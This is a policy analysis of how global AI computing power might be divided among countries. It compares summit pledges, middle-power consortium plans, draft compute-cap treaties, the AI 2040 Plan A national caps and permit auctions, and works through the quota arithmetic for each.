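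At the same session Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian official, presented a proposed platform called MAITRI, through which countries could share computing, data and AI models. Garg had led the summit's working group on AI resources with Kenya and Egypt. Countries could choose whether to join and which parts to adopt. Because none would have to contribute, MAITRI would need no rule for how much each country gives or receives. Garg said that most countries the group consulted wanted "agency in AI" as well as access, with systems that suit their own languages and priorities.

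The summit's main text, the New Delhi Declaration, is just as undemanding. Its first theme is democratising AI resources. The South Centre, which describes the wording as aspirational, reports in a policy brief that 92 countries had signed it by March 2026. The signatories include the United States and China, according to *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026), an editorial in the Emirati newspaper The National. The United States, which has 72% of the world's compute, could endorse equitable sharing because signing did not commit it to giving up any chips.

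Two coalitions of campaign groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, want something more substantial. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) calls on the UN Dialogue to invest in global public compute. The Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). In the full text, also published by CIPESA (2026), an African member of the Alliance, the coalitions propose a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. A central hub would coordinate research centres in many places and give researchers and innovators from developing countries access to computing. The coalitions do not say how large the scheme should be or who should pay what. It would still need a rule for dividing computing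 time, but its managers could choose between projects without giving each state a share.

One speaker in New Delhi, the technology entrepreneur Shikoh Gitau, estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5% of that. A chip running day and night provides 8,760 hours a year, so the whole need comes to about 285 chips, or 570 if they are idle half the time. Under equal per-capita shares, Africa would have a quota of 3.2 million H100-equivalents, thousands of times more. Gitau's figure can hardly include everything Africans might do with AI, since a single popular chatbot would use far more. It may be closer to what researchers and start-ups could use soon. If so, a modest donation would help them more than a very large quota. Gitau was already discussing 1.5 million GPU-hours with the UN's development programme and Italy.

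Countries that received chips might not be able to use them. Nigeria ranks first in Gitau's index of demand for compute but has a weak electricity supply and weak institutions. Martin Tisné, France's envoy for public-interest AI, warned in the same session against data centres that become "white elephants" because local developers lack suitable data, models or skills.

Sharing chips across borders might avoid some of this waste. Shaun Seow, who runs a network of Asian philanthropists, was sceptical, partly because signals between India and Indonesia take 50 to 100 milliseconds. That delay would rule out some uses, but a clinic waiting for a written answer would barely notice it, and it would not affect someone training a model on the distant chips. Seow's more serious objection is that many countries require companies to process certain data at home. A hospital under such a law could not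 use a shared facility abroad for its patients' records.

### Services, money and skills

China offers services and training. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with six groups of states, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training places come to about eight per country per year across some 130 developing countries. The new pledges include no chips or computing time, possibly because China is itself short of advanced chips.

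China may deliver much of this offer through the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which it launched just before the conference. The organisation's aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the organisation as a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. Schaefer thinks Xi is betting that it will attract states that cannot afford the best American models. Schaefer considers the offer better than most of China's earlier attempts to found such bodies, which had little success. But Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that it is working.

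The main funding proposal is a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for in New Delhi and the South Centre supports. It would pay for skills and data as well as affordable computing. If the fund spent everything on chips, at an assumed $25,000 per H100-equivalent, it could buy 120,000, or 0.7% of the world's stock. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, or about $3 billion every day and a half, much of it on AI.

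According to a 2025 report by Guterres, the fund would help every country secure a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This is the closest any of these officials comes to proposing an allocation, but it is a guaranteed minimum rather than a share of the world's compute. If American companies doubled their compute, a country entitled to 1% of the world total would get more, but a country with a guaranteed minimum would not. The UN could also provide this minimum without limiting anyone else's compute, so the United States could keep building as fast as it liked.

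The two campaign coalitions base their claim to funding on common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), the climate principle that all states share a duty but owe different amounts. They argue that trade, tax and patent rules move wealth from poor countries to rich ones, and that poor communities supply labour, minerals, land and water to an industry they do not control. They therefore want global commitments to pay for AI infrastructure and models in the South. In the climate talks, CBDR also meant that rich countries would accept limits first, but the coalitions do not ask for limits on rich countries' compute.

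The joint statement does, however, call for a worldwide halt to selling or using AI that seriously threatens human rights, such as spyware, autonomous weapons and software that identifies people from a distance. A compute quota would do little about these, because a police force can run face recognition on a small number of chips. Campaigners who care mainly about how governments and companies use AI therefore have less reason to ask for compute limits.

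The demands on skills are more practical. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) puts financing and capacity-building first. The South Centre wants states to make technology transfer mandatory and combine it with technical assistance, arguing that access does little for people who cannot use what they receive.

### A vote over the rules

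Nearly everyone at these meetings said that more countries should help write the rules. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The South Centre wants developing countries to have an "equal voice" in AI policies and standards, and wants the UN to remain the main forum.

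Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so developing countries can win there. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. But the panel only assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue is a forum where governments exchange ideas. Neither body could set a world total for compute or order anyone to switch off a chip. A powerful state might accept equal votes in such forums because they have so little power.

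China's new organisation could give its members another international forum. Representatives of 29 countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam followed on 31 July. Many states have not joined so far, though 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to the World AI Conference (WAIC), according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

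Joining may put a state at odds with the United States, which leads a rival grouping called Pax Silica. That grouping coordinates AI supply chains and has 24 signatories. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, telling partners they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Kazakhstan had already signed up to both groupings. The letter is undated and Washington may never send it, but a state that wanted both a vote in the Shanghai grouping and American chips would have reason to worry.

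Cai and Guan (2026), two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, think seats matter less than diplomats suggest. In *The Differentiated Global South*, they argue that it is easy to add developing countries to a list of signatories, but that real inclusion means being able to test AI models, regulate what the state buys, build datasets and get computing power. This is a fair criticism of the New Delhi Declaration, and it applies equally to the organisation their own government was launching that month.

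### India, the Gulf states and small islands

Developing countries also differ in what they want. Cai and Guan group them by capability (infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions) and by what their governments want from AI. Most African Union members put development first. South-East Asian states try to balance outside rules. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have enough capability to pursue their own technology and regulations. Pacific and Caribbean island states mostly work through regional and international bodies and depend on rules others have drafted.

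Cai and Guan expect these states to cooperate loosely on particular issues, such as the price of computing, open models and data in local languages, rather than form a single bloc soon. As evidence of the gaps, they report that Africa has about 260 data centres and the United States more than 4,400. Data centre counts are a poor guide to compute, however. On the same figures, China has about 369, fewer than Germany or Britain, although it has far more AI computing than either.

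This scheme groups India with the United Arab Emirates, but an allocation formula would divide them. The table applies two rules to a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, using rounded population and GDP figures.

| | Population | Equal per-capita quota (H100-equivalents) | Quota by GDP (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 3.1 million | 700,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | 11 million | 23,000 | 80,000 |
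| Fiji | 930,000 | 1,900 | 900 |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | 20 | 10 |

India would gain a great deal from a rule based on population. The Emirates would have to stop building almost at once, since one data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would exceed their quota under either rule. Their government wants to build and export computing. The National reports that G42, an Emirati company, is helping to build a supercomputer in India with an American chip firm and an Indian state research centre. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, finds that China, India and the Gulf states are all expanding what they offer other developing countries. Because Gulf states are sellers, they have more to gain from open markets than from any quota based on population.

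The formula makes almost no difference to small island states. Tuvalu's 20 chips would not support much of an AI industry, and no other rule would give it enough to do so. A government in that position could reasonably trade its chips for reliable access to someone else's AI service. Islands might pool their quotas, but even fifty states the size of Fiji would have fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents between them.

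Economists who advise poor countries mostly tell them not to compete in building AI. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, written for the Center for Global Development, Grigorian (2026) argues that governments with high public debt have little room for expensive AI industrial policies, whose full cost they often measure badly. Grigorian argues that they would do better to adopt existing technology, by improving governance and making it easier for businesses to use AI productively. The scale of the spending supports this argument, since filling Africa's equal per-capita quota would cost about $81 billion at $25,000 per H100-equivalent, excluding buildings and power stations.

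The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that developing countries don't need to build the largest models, but that importing AI tools isn't enough. It recommends that countries adapt the tools to local languages, institutions and data, keep their systems compatible with several suppliers, and add skills and infrastructure over time. Much of the benefit could come from "small AI", cheap tools for particular tasks that work over basic phones. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds that weak electricity, data, skills and institutions hold back adoption. A compute quota would not supply any of these.

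Relying on adoption leaves a country dependent on foreign suppliers. The World Bank's advice to use several suppliers only partly solves this, because it would not help much if every good supplier were in the same two countries and both governments imposed restrictions at once. A stock of openly released models that the country could run on its own modest hardware would protect it better, which may be why the South Centre lists open-source AI among its priorities. Adoption and capacity-building conflict less than they seem to, because a country that wants to switch suppliers needs some chips and engineers of its own.

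### The middle powers' plans

Middle powers can afford more than developing countries and have more ambitious goals. The Oxford plan, by Adrien Abecassis and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutes, proposes a joint project to build some of the world's most capable AI systems. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries such as France, Japan and Canada must either rely on American or Chinese AI and risk losing access to it, or avoid it and fall behind economically and militarily. No country in this position can keep up alone, but they might be able to if they work together.

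The plan starts with little compute. Abecassis and colleagues count 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. Those six have slightly less than Huawei's single site at Horinger. The figures cover only known clusters, so the ratios may be misleading.

Most of the pooled compute would have to come from new sites. Abecassis and colleagues point to Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 GPUs, and to five EU gigafactories planned for 2027. The gigafactories have since fallen behind schedule. The European Commission invited bids for up to seven in July 2026, and Brookings does not expect the first to operate until about mid-2028. Split evenly among seven sites, the planned €30 billion (about $35 billion) of public and private money would come to $5 billion each. Abecassis and colleagues project that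 a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028, so the full sum would cover only one, if European governments agreed on where to put it.

Their case rests on talent and efficiency as well as chips. They calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and they hope that a well-funded public project would bring many of them home. They also think the partnership could get good results from less hardware, as the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral have done. But both companies came close to the leading models without matching them, so these examples don't fully support the plan's claim that a partnership could reach the frontier.

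Brookings sets a more modest goal. It argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of AI, and should keep just enough capacity to choose between suppliers and have some bargaining power. Under what Brookings calls "modular sovereignty", they would pool what needs scale, including large training runs and computing centres, and keep national control over how they use the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, where buyers care about who controls the technology as well as its price.

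Brookings sees government purchasing as the best source of demand. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, compared with the €10 billion of public money available for gigafactories. If European, Japanese and South Korean governments committed part of their budgets in advance and opened their tenders to one another's companies, those companies could borrow against the orders. Brookings estimates a serious effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years and admits current funding falls far short.

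The two plans differ most over whether middle powers need their own leading model. Brookings notes that anyone can get Chinese models close to the frontier very cheaply, which weakens the case for building another. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to stop companies from releasing such models once they become dangerous enough. Some evidence now supports the view that these models could become unavailable. In the DigiChina collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cites reports that Beijing may restrict access to open Chinese models, and Schaefer observes that rising costs give Chinese companies a reason to stop releasing them. But Xi endorsed open source in Shanghai. If Chinese companies did close their models, Brookings's cheaper strategy would lose one of its main supports.

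Both plans would leave the United States with influence over chips. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings treats as a starting point, will use about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs, and Abecassis and colleagues assume that American companies will keep selling to the partnership. The risk of this dependence became more concrete in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to temporarily suspend two of its models for all users. Brookings therefore suggests that middle powers jointly buy chips and keep some in reserve. Neither plan proposes a limit on American or Chinese compute.

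### Counting a pooled project

National quotas would complicate such a project because its chips would be in fewer places than its owners and users. Abecassis and colleagues want fewer core sites than members, since concentrated computing performs slightly better and brings talented people together. Suppose Canada, South Korea, Germany and Japan build a cluster of 300,000 H100-equivalents in Canada and own equal shares of it. The table compares their equal per-capita quotas with what an inspector would count against each country.

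| | Equal per-capita quota | Counted by territory | Counted by ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 86,000 | 300,000 | 75,000 |
| South Korea | 108,000 | 0 | 75,000 |
| Germany | 174,000 | 0 | 75,000 |
| Japan | 256,000 | 0 | 75,000 |

Counting by territory would put Canada at more than three times its limit, although the four countries together use less than half their combined quota. The partners would have to spread the chips across their territories, lend Canada their unused quota or persuade the other parties to treat them as one state. The Kyoto Protocol set a precedent by letting European Union members meet their emissions targets jointly. If the group missed its combined target, each country was responsible for the emissions level it had accepted.

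Counting chips by ownership works better for shared facilities, but only if the partners can say who owns what. Under the "contribution-for-access" principle that Brookings recommends, members might contribute money, energy, data or promises to buy in exchange for rights to use the facilities. Canada might supply electricity and South Korea memory chips. The partners would need to agree on what each contribution was worth. The simplest rule would be to count the chips against members' quotas in proportion to their rights to use the cluster. A member with a right to a third of the computing time would then have to declare a third of the chips.

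Counting compute by use would be hardest during training, when the system has no users yet. The partners could count training compute against each member's quota according to its rights in the finished model, then switch to actual use once people began sending requests. If Japanese companies sent most of the requests, more compute would count against Japan's quota, which might leave less for its own national projects.

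The counting method would also affect foreign companies' data centres. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to use as little foreign-owned compute as possible. Under a territorial rule, an American company's data centre in Frankfurt would use up German quota without adding to the compute the partnership controls. Under an ownership rule, it would count against the United States. Germany would therefore prefer an ownership rule for compliance, but if past holdings affected the size of its quota, it would want those holdings counted by territory. The chips that Brookings wants held in reserve would also use up quota under a limit on capacity, even while they sat in a warehouse.

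The allocation rule could influence which countries the partnership invites. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada would together have about 9 of 100 units if quotas were equal per person, and about 29, more than the United States, if they were proportional to GDP. Brookings names India as a possible later member. Adding India would triple the group's quota under the population rule but raise it by only about a seventh under the GDP rule. The partners would also have to decide whether a member that leaves can take its quota with it. If it can, then under the population rule India could stop a training run by leaving with 18 of the group's 27 units.

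## What do proposals for limiting compute offer each state?

No government has offered another a national compute quota. Researchers have drafted several agreements that would limit compute, but most set a single limit for everyone, so they don't have to divide compute among states.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a treaty article by article. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement with a similar limit and more detail on inspection. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that one international body do all of the most advanced AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would let states buy the best chips only if they accepted oversight. *AI 2040* (AI Futures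 Project, July 2026), a long scenario that recommends a course called Plan A, includes national totals.

| Proposal | What it caps | How it sets national shares | What states without frontier AI receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Any AI system, at 10²⁴ FLOP | Same limit for every state | A promise to work on benefit sharing |
| Scher and colleagues | Any new training run, at 10²⁴ FLOP | Same limit for every state | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
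| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | Advanced development outside one international body | One body does the work for all | A share of the benefits |
| Belfield | Large training runs, through oversight | Access depends on accepting the rules | The right to buy advanced chips |
| AI Futures Project | Growth of compute and robots | National caps, such as 5 billion H100-equivalents for the US in 2032 | Published research, and payments for hosting data centres |

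### The same threshold for every state

Under Miotti's draft, every state would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and would regulate those that took between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. The ban would cover both military and civilian systems. It would also cover possession and use, so on a literal reading American and Chinese companies would have to switch off many of the systems they sell today. A state that had never trained a large model would lose only the systems it bought from those companies.

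Scher and colleagues use the same threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP but would ban only new training runs above it. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Companies could keep running their existing systems, which makes the agreement easier for leading states to accept but also less equal, because those states would keep models that nobody else could lawfully train. This grandfathers finished systems instead of chips. Lagging states could still download some models above the threshold, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

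The limit might prevent people from adapting those models. If inspectors added the original training run to the total, nobody could lawfully retrain DeepSeek-R1 to work better in Swahili, because the model is already over the limit. If they counted only the new computation, most such projects would probably be small enough to be allowed.

A limit this low would let very small states carry out the largest permitted training run. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 would need about 29,000 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. An equal per-capita quota would give Fiji 1,900 chips, enough to finish in about two weeks if it had the engineers. Tuvalu would have 20 chips and need four years. The United States could not train a larger new system than Fiji could, but it would have millions of chips to run its older, better systems.

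Both drafts allow the thresholds to change, and Miotti expects them to fall as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a run of about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP would produce what takes 10²⁴ today, so the limit would have to fall by the same factor to keep out the same systems. A state that spent those years building its first data centre would face a much tighter limit than earlier entrants did. Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, the leaders' old models would remain in service throughout.

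Miotti's draft also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. The draft would need a rule for converting these operations into 32-bit ones, or a company could argue that its training run used almost no FLOP.

Neither draft limits how many chips a state owns, but Scher and colleagues would require states to keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about 18 days but would need five years for 10²⁴, so someone with an unmonitored cluster that size could fairly easily break the rule requiring approval above 10²², but not the main ban above 10²⁴.

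The rule would reach well beyond the big American companies. About 285 chips would meet Shikoh Gitau's estimate of Africa's needs. Even these would have to go into monitored facilities unless their owners spread them over 18 sites, where they would be of little use for jobs that need the chips to work together. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first. Scher and colleagues hope to replace much of this access with tamper-resistant controls on the chips, which would mean fewer visits but would also let someone outside the country restrict what the chips do.

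The two drafts also differ in who would change the limits. Miotti leaves this to a new international agency and an annual conference in Geneva. Scher and colleagues would create an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so most states would accept limits that those two governments could change. Other powerful states might join later, but the designers want to keep the council small so that it can act quickly.

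Scher and colleagues also explain why the United States and China would need other states to join. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. To bring in other states, they suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions if those offers are not enough. The coalition would also control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. A state that stayed out would therefore lose access to chips it can buy today, so part of what members receive is permission to keep buying them.

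Miotti's draft is vaguer about what states would receive. Parties would cooperate "in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, but the draft names no measure, amount or deadline, so a rich state could comply for years by attending meetings without sharing any benefits.

Belfield's chip agreement is more definite because it would give states access to the most advanced AI hardware if they accepted oversight and verifiable controls on large training runs. An International AI Agency would monitor whether each country's regulation met the standard. But the exporting states would still control the supply, and a poor country would gain only the right to buy chips that cost about $25,000 each.

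### National caps in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, recommends Plan A but does not present it as the most likely future. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, so dozens of them around the world can catch up with the leaders.

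Participating countries limit the growth of compute and robots to fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. The compute cap is about 290 times Stanford HAI's estimate of the whole world's compute in 2026. Companies want more than the caps allow, so permits become expensive, at around $200,000 per robot.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts the increase in total compute at about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Growth would be slightly more than fourfold a year for the first three years, then slow to a little less than one doubling a year for the next seven. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, describe a limit of one doubling a year, which fits the later period.

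Limiting every state to the same growth rate would amount to grandfathering. Suppose the United States starts with 12.3 million H100-equivalents, 72% of today's total, and a lagging state starts with 1,000. If each may quadruple its compute every year, after four years the United States could have 3.1 billion and the lagging state 256,000, the same ratio as at the start. A state that started with no chips could never lawfully install one. Negotiators could fix this with a guaranteed minimum, or they could apply the growth limit only to the world total and divide the increase by another rule.

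Larsen (2026) lists suggestions for further work on *Plan A* and describes cap-and-trade on compute as a key part of the plan's industrial policy. Larsen asks how governments could define a robot cap, since robots, unlike chips, have no natural common measure of performance. The list does not include dividing the compute cap among countries.

Robots would complicate the division because China leads in robots and the United States leads in compute. Suppose China has 45 of every 100 robots and the United States has 8.

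| Rule | US compute | US robots | China's compute | China's robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 72 | 8 | 10 | 45 |
| Blend, *w* = 0.5 | 38 | 6 | 13.5 | 31 |
| Equal per-capita shares | 4 | 4 | 17 | 17 |

American negotiators would want compute caps based on existing numbers but would object to the same rule for robots. Chinese negotiators would want the reverse. Equal per-capita shares would reduce China's lead in robots, though it would still have about four times as many as the United States. No single rule stands out as the one both would settle on, and they would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. They could trade one advantage for the other by basing both caps on existing numbers, but this would leave all other states with 18 units of compute and 47 of robots. They could also sign the compute agreement first and leave robots for a year or two, but China would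 then give up its best bargaining chip.

Critics also object that Plan A lacks an adequate procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, governments prohibit a training method if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. Agreements usually replace some of this bargaining with rules, as the World Trade Organization's system for trade disputes does. Without rules, a state cannot know what would entitle it to a larger cap or what might reduce its current one. Adding rules would be difficult, because the United States and China would each reject a procedure that let the other win, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

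The plan's proponents have replied that they debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. They think open research and the ability to shut down a rival's data centres would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers no agreement, but it offers little to a small state, which has almost no bargaining power and would gain most from a fixed rule.

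Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that even the American president could deliver the American side of the deal. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts would hear claims over property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. This affects how far other states can rely on an American promise of access. A later president could drop a promise made by executive decision far more easily than one the Senate had approved.

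### What Plan A gives other countries

Published research is probably the most durable benefit other countries would get, because nobody can take the knowledge back once engineers in Brazil or Nigeria have read how an algorithm works. However, the proposal advises against releasing the trained models themselves, partly because a secret project could use them. A country would know how to build a model but would still need enough compute under its cap to do so. Publication without compute would help the EU and India much more than Fiji.

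*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a deal in which some countries host American or Chinese data centres in return for money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. The deal is meant to let the United States and China put each other's chips out of action if it collapses, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. In a passage the summary quotes, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where each would struggle to defend them against the other. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, but China would destroy the chips first.

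If quotas were based on where chips are located, Canada and Mongolia would be among the world's largest holders of compute, although neither would control much of it, so counting by ownership would describe the arrangement better. Both countries would also lose their income from hosting the chips if the deal failed, when they might need it most, and two armies would have reason to fight over their power stations.

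Plan A also includes a cash payment, the citizens' dividend, which Rodriguez and Cox say comes from the sale of permits. In 2032 it is $45,000 for each American. If the US government sold permits for all 80 million robots at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 per American, so the figures are at least consistent. The same $16 trillion would be about $2,000 for each person on Earth. According to a comment on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI*, the authors made the dividend smaller for people outside the United States because they thought this more plausible.

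Users abroad might also worry about who could read their requests to an AI system. The plan would limit services that keep no record of consumers' requests to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. If that capacity were divided by population, India would get 18,000 and Germany about 1,000. All other requests would go through systems whose records a regulator might inspect. A foreign ministry that depended on such a system would want to know which country's regulator could inspect its records.

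Plan A can offer something to every state because total compute keeps rising, but that growth also makes a breakdown more dangerous. Forethought compares the extra chips to dry tinder, because the deal restrains software progress while companies go on building data centres. If it collapsed, developers would have far more compute to race with than when it began. Larsen estimates that a tenfold reduction in compute would make an explosive phase of AI progress about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relation held over a hundredfold change, the extra compute built by 2033 could make that phase 36 times faster. Larsen accepts that a version limiting compute more tightly might answer the objection and be easier to enforce. Tighter limits would also leave governments with less growth to share.

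### Limits on buying chips

Another plan on Larsen's list, "GPU Arms Control", is closer to a system of national quotas. Countries would agree to limit either their stock of GPUs or the flow of new ones, much as earlier treaties limited weapons. The entry is one sentence long, and Larsen offers it as a scenario somebody should write.

The choice between capping stock and capping flow would matter a great deal to lagging states. Suppose every country may install up to 1 million H100-equivalents a year and chips last five years. The United States starts with 12.3 million and a lagging state with 100,000. After five years all the original chips have worn out, and each country has at most 5 million, whatever it started with. In general, a country's stock settles at its yearly allowance multiplied by the lifetime of a chip.

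A limit on purchases would therefore phase out grandfathering without forcing anyone to scrap a working chip. It resembles contraction and convergence, but the convergence date would be set by how fast chips wear out rather than by negotiation. American companies' stock of chips would shrink for several years, though, and they might respond by keeping old chips running longer. Few lagging states could use an allowance of 1 million chips, since doing so would cost them $25 billion a year. They would gain more if they could sell what they did not use.

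Customs officers and chip factories could help verify a limit on purchases. Smuggled chips would be a greater problem than under a limit on stock, because inspectors who missed a shipment when it arrived could not count it later unless they also checked what each country held.

### An international body that holds the compute

States could avoid dividing the most dangerous compute by giving it to an organisation they own together. *Taking control* (2023) proposes three levels of control. Developers below a danger threshold would carry on as before, those above it would need a review, and only the jointly owned organisation, MAGIC, could work above a higher moratorium threshold. MAGIC would also set both thresholds. If it set the moratorium threshold too low out of caution, it would take over work that companies could do safely, and if it set it too high, outsiders could build the systems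 MAGIC exists to control.

Most existing AI work would continue under this plan, so a lagging state could still use ordinary AI services in its clinics and schools. Its access to the most advanced systems would depend on the consortium's rules. The expected founders are the United States and a few other countries that together oversee most advanced AI development. They would start with national moratoriums and turn these into a treaty. Leading states would therefore write most of the rules before others joined, and whether the plan achieved its aim of distributing benefits equitably would depend on those rules.

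A later design goes further by proposing an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would keep most frontier compute in a few secure facilities. It would at first make decisions much as the European Coal and Steel Community did, through which six countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1952. Willing countries such as France and Britain could start the organisation and leave membership open. It could halt dangerous work by cutting off access to its own chips and models. Member states would keep separate means of stopping it, ranging from shared off-switches to acting alone in an extreme case.

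An off-switch would give a lagging state the power to stop the leaders' most advanced work, which no quota could, but it would not let that state use the computing itself. If each of 50 members could shut everything down, and each had an independent 1% chance a year of doing so for a bad reason, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 40% a year. Requiring several members to act together would reduce that risk but also weaken each member's protection.

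The members would also have to divide computing time, votes and the income from what the organisation developed. Each could follow a different rule, such as votes by population and computing time by scientific merit, which would be harder to arrange with national quotas. The country hosting a facility would have an advantage, since its police could surround the building. Spreading the compute across sites in several countries would reduce this advantage, provided no single site had enough to carry on without the rest.

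Two other versions would concentrate control further. Belfield's fourth institution is a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. It would share its benefits more broadly than a purely national project, but states outside the alliance would have no say in how broadly. Larsen's "CERN for AI" would be an international project, with all competing projects kept substantially behind it. A state that joined would give up the chance to build its own leading system, so it would need to trust that the project would still serve it after a dispute with other members.

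### Selling permits

A permit auction could divide compute by price instead of by formula. Governments would set a total, and companies would bid for the right to use part of it. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau describes national governments as the sellers in Plan A. Each government can then sell only what its national cap allows, so somebody still has to set the caps. The revenue goes to the states with the largest caps.

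An international body could instead hold a single auction of permits for new chips, so no state would need a quota. If it let today's total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents grow by 25% in a year and sold the 4.3 million new permits for $5,000 each, it would raise about $21 billion, seven times the size of the proposed Global Fund for AI. The chips would go to the highest bidders, who are currently mostly American, and other states would receive money.

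States would then have to divide the money, and they could use most of the climate rules to do so. Equal payments per person would give India 18% of it. Greenhouse Development Rights would give the poorest countries more. However, American companies would provide most of the revenue, and a US administration that disliked the fund's spending could order them to stop paying. A fund with several years' income in reserve would be less vulnerable to such an order.

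Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, include state-issued compute and robot permits among the policies that might limit inequality once AI can do every economically valuable task. They argue that income would then go increasingly to the owners of the physical capital AI needs, mainly compute and robots, and that wages would matter less and less. In their view, taxes and payments that reached the owners of this capital would reduce inequality, while policies aimed at other sources of income would gradually stop working.

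One model separates domestic capital from foreign-owned capital, whose earnings go abroad. If data centres in a country earned $10 billion a year and foreigners owned 90% of them, residents would receive $1 billion before tax. A government can tax or license the data centres on its territory, but it cannot do this when its people rent AI services from another country, as they do in most lagging states. By this reasoning, a share of the income from an international auction would be worth more to lagging states in the long run than a discount on AI services.

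Regulators could also give permits directly to companies. European factories receive some of their carbon permits free, based on their output multiplied by an efficiency benchmark. For AI, a regulator might allow each company one unit of computing per million standard requests. A company that needed only 0.8 units could sell the other 0.2, and one that needed 1.3 would have to buy 0.3. Companies in any country would gain by making their systems more efficient.

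Each country's share of permits would depend on the AI companies located there. If an American company answered 900 million requests and a Kenyan one 10 million, the American company would get 90 times as many permits. An efficient Kenyan company could earn a little by selling its surplus permits, but a country without AI companies would get nothing. The regulator would control access and could tighten the benchmark each year. Training would need a separate rule, because training a new system involves no customer requests to count.

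### Access that a supplier can withdraw

States without frontier AI might accept chips, computing time, services or money instead of a national share of compute. These differ in how quickly a supplier could withdraw them and in what the state would then have left.

| Benefit | Who controls it | How a supplier could withdraw it | What the receiving state would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on its own territory | The receiving state, unless the chips have remote controls | Refuse replacements, or lock the chips remotely | Working chips for up to about six years |
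| Computing time abroad | The data centre's owner and the host government | Close the account | Models it had already trained and copied home |
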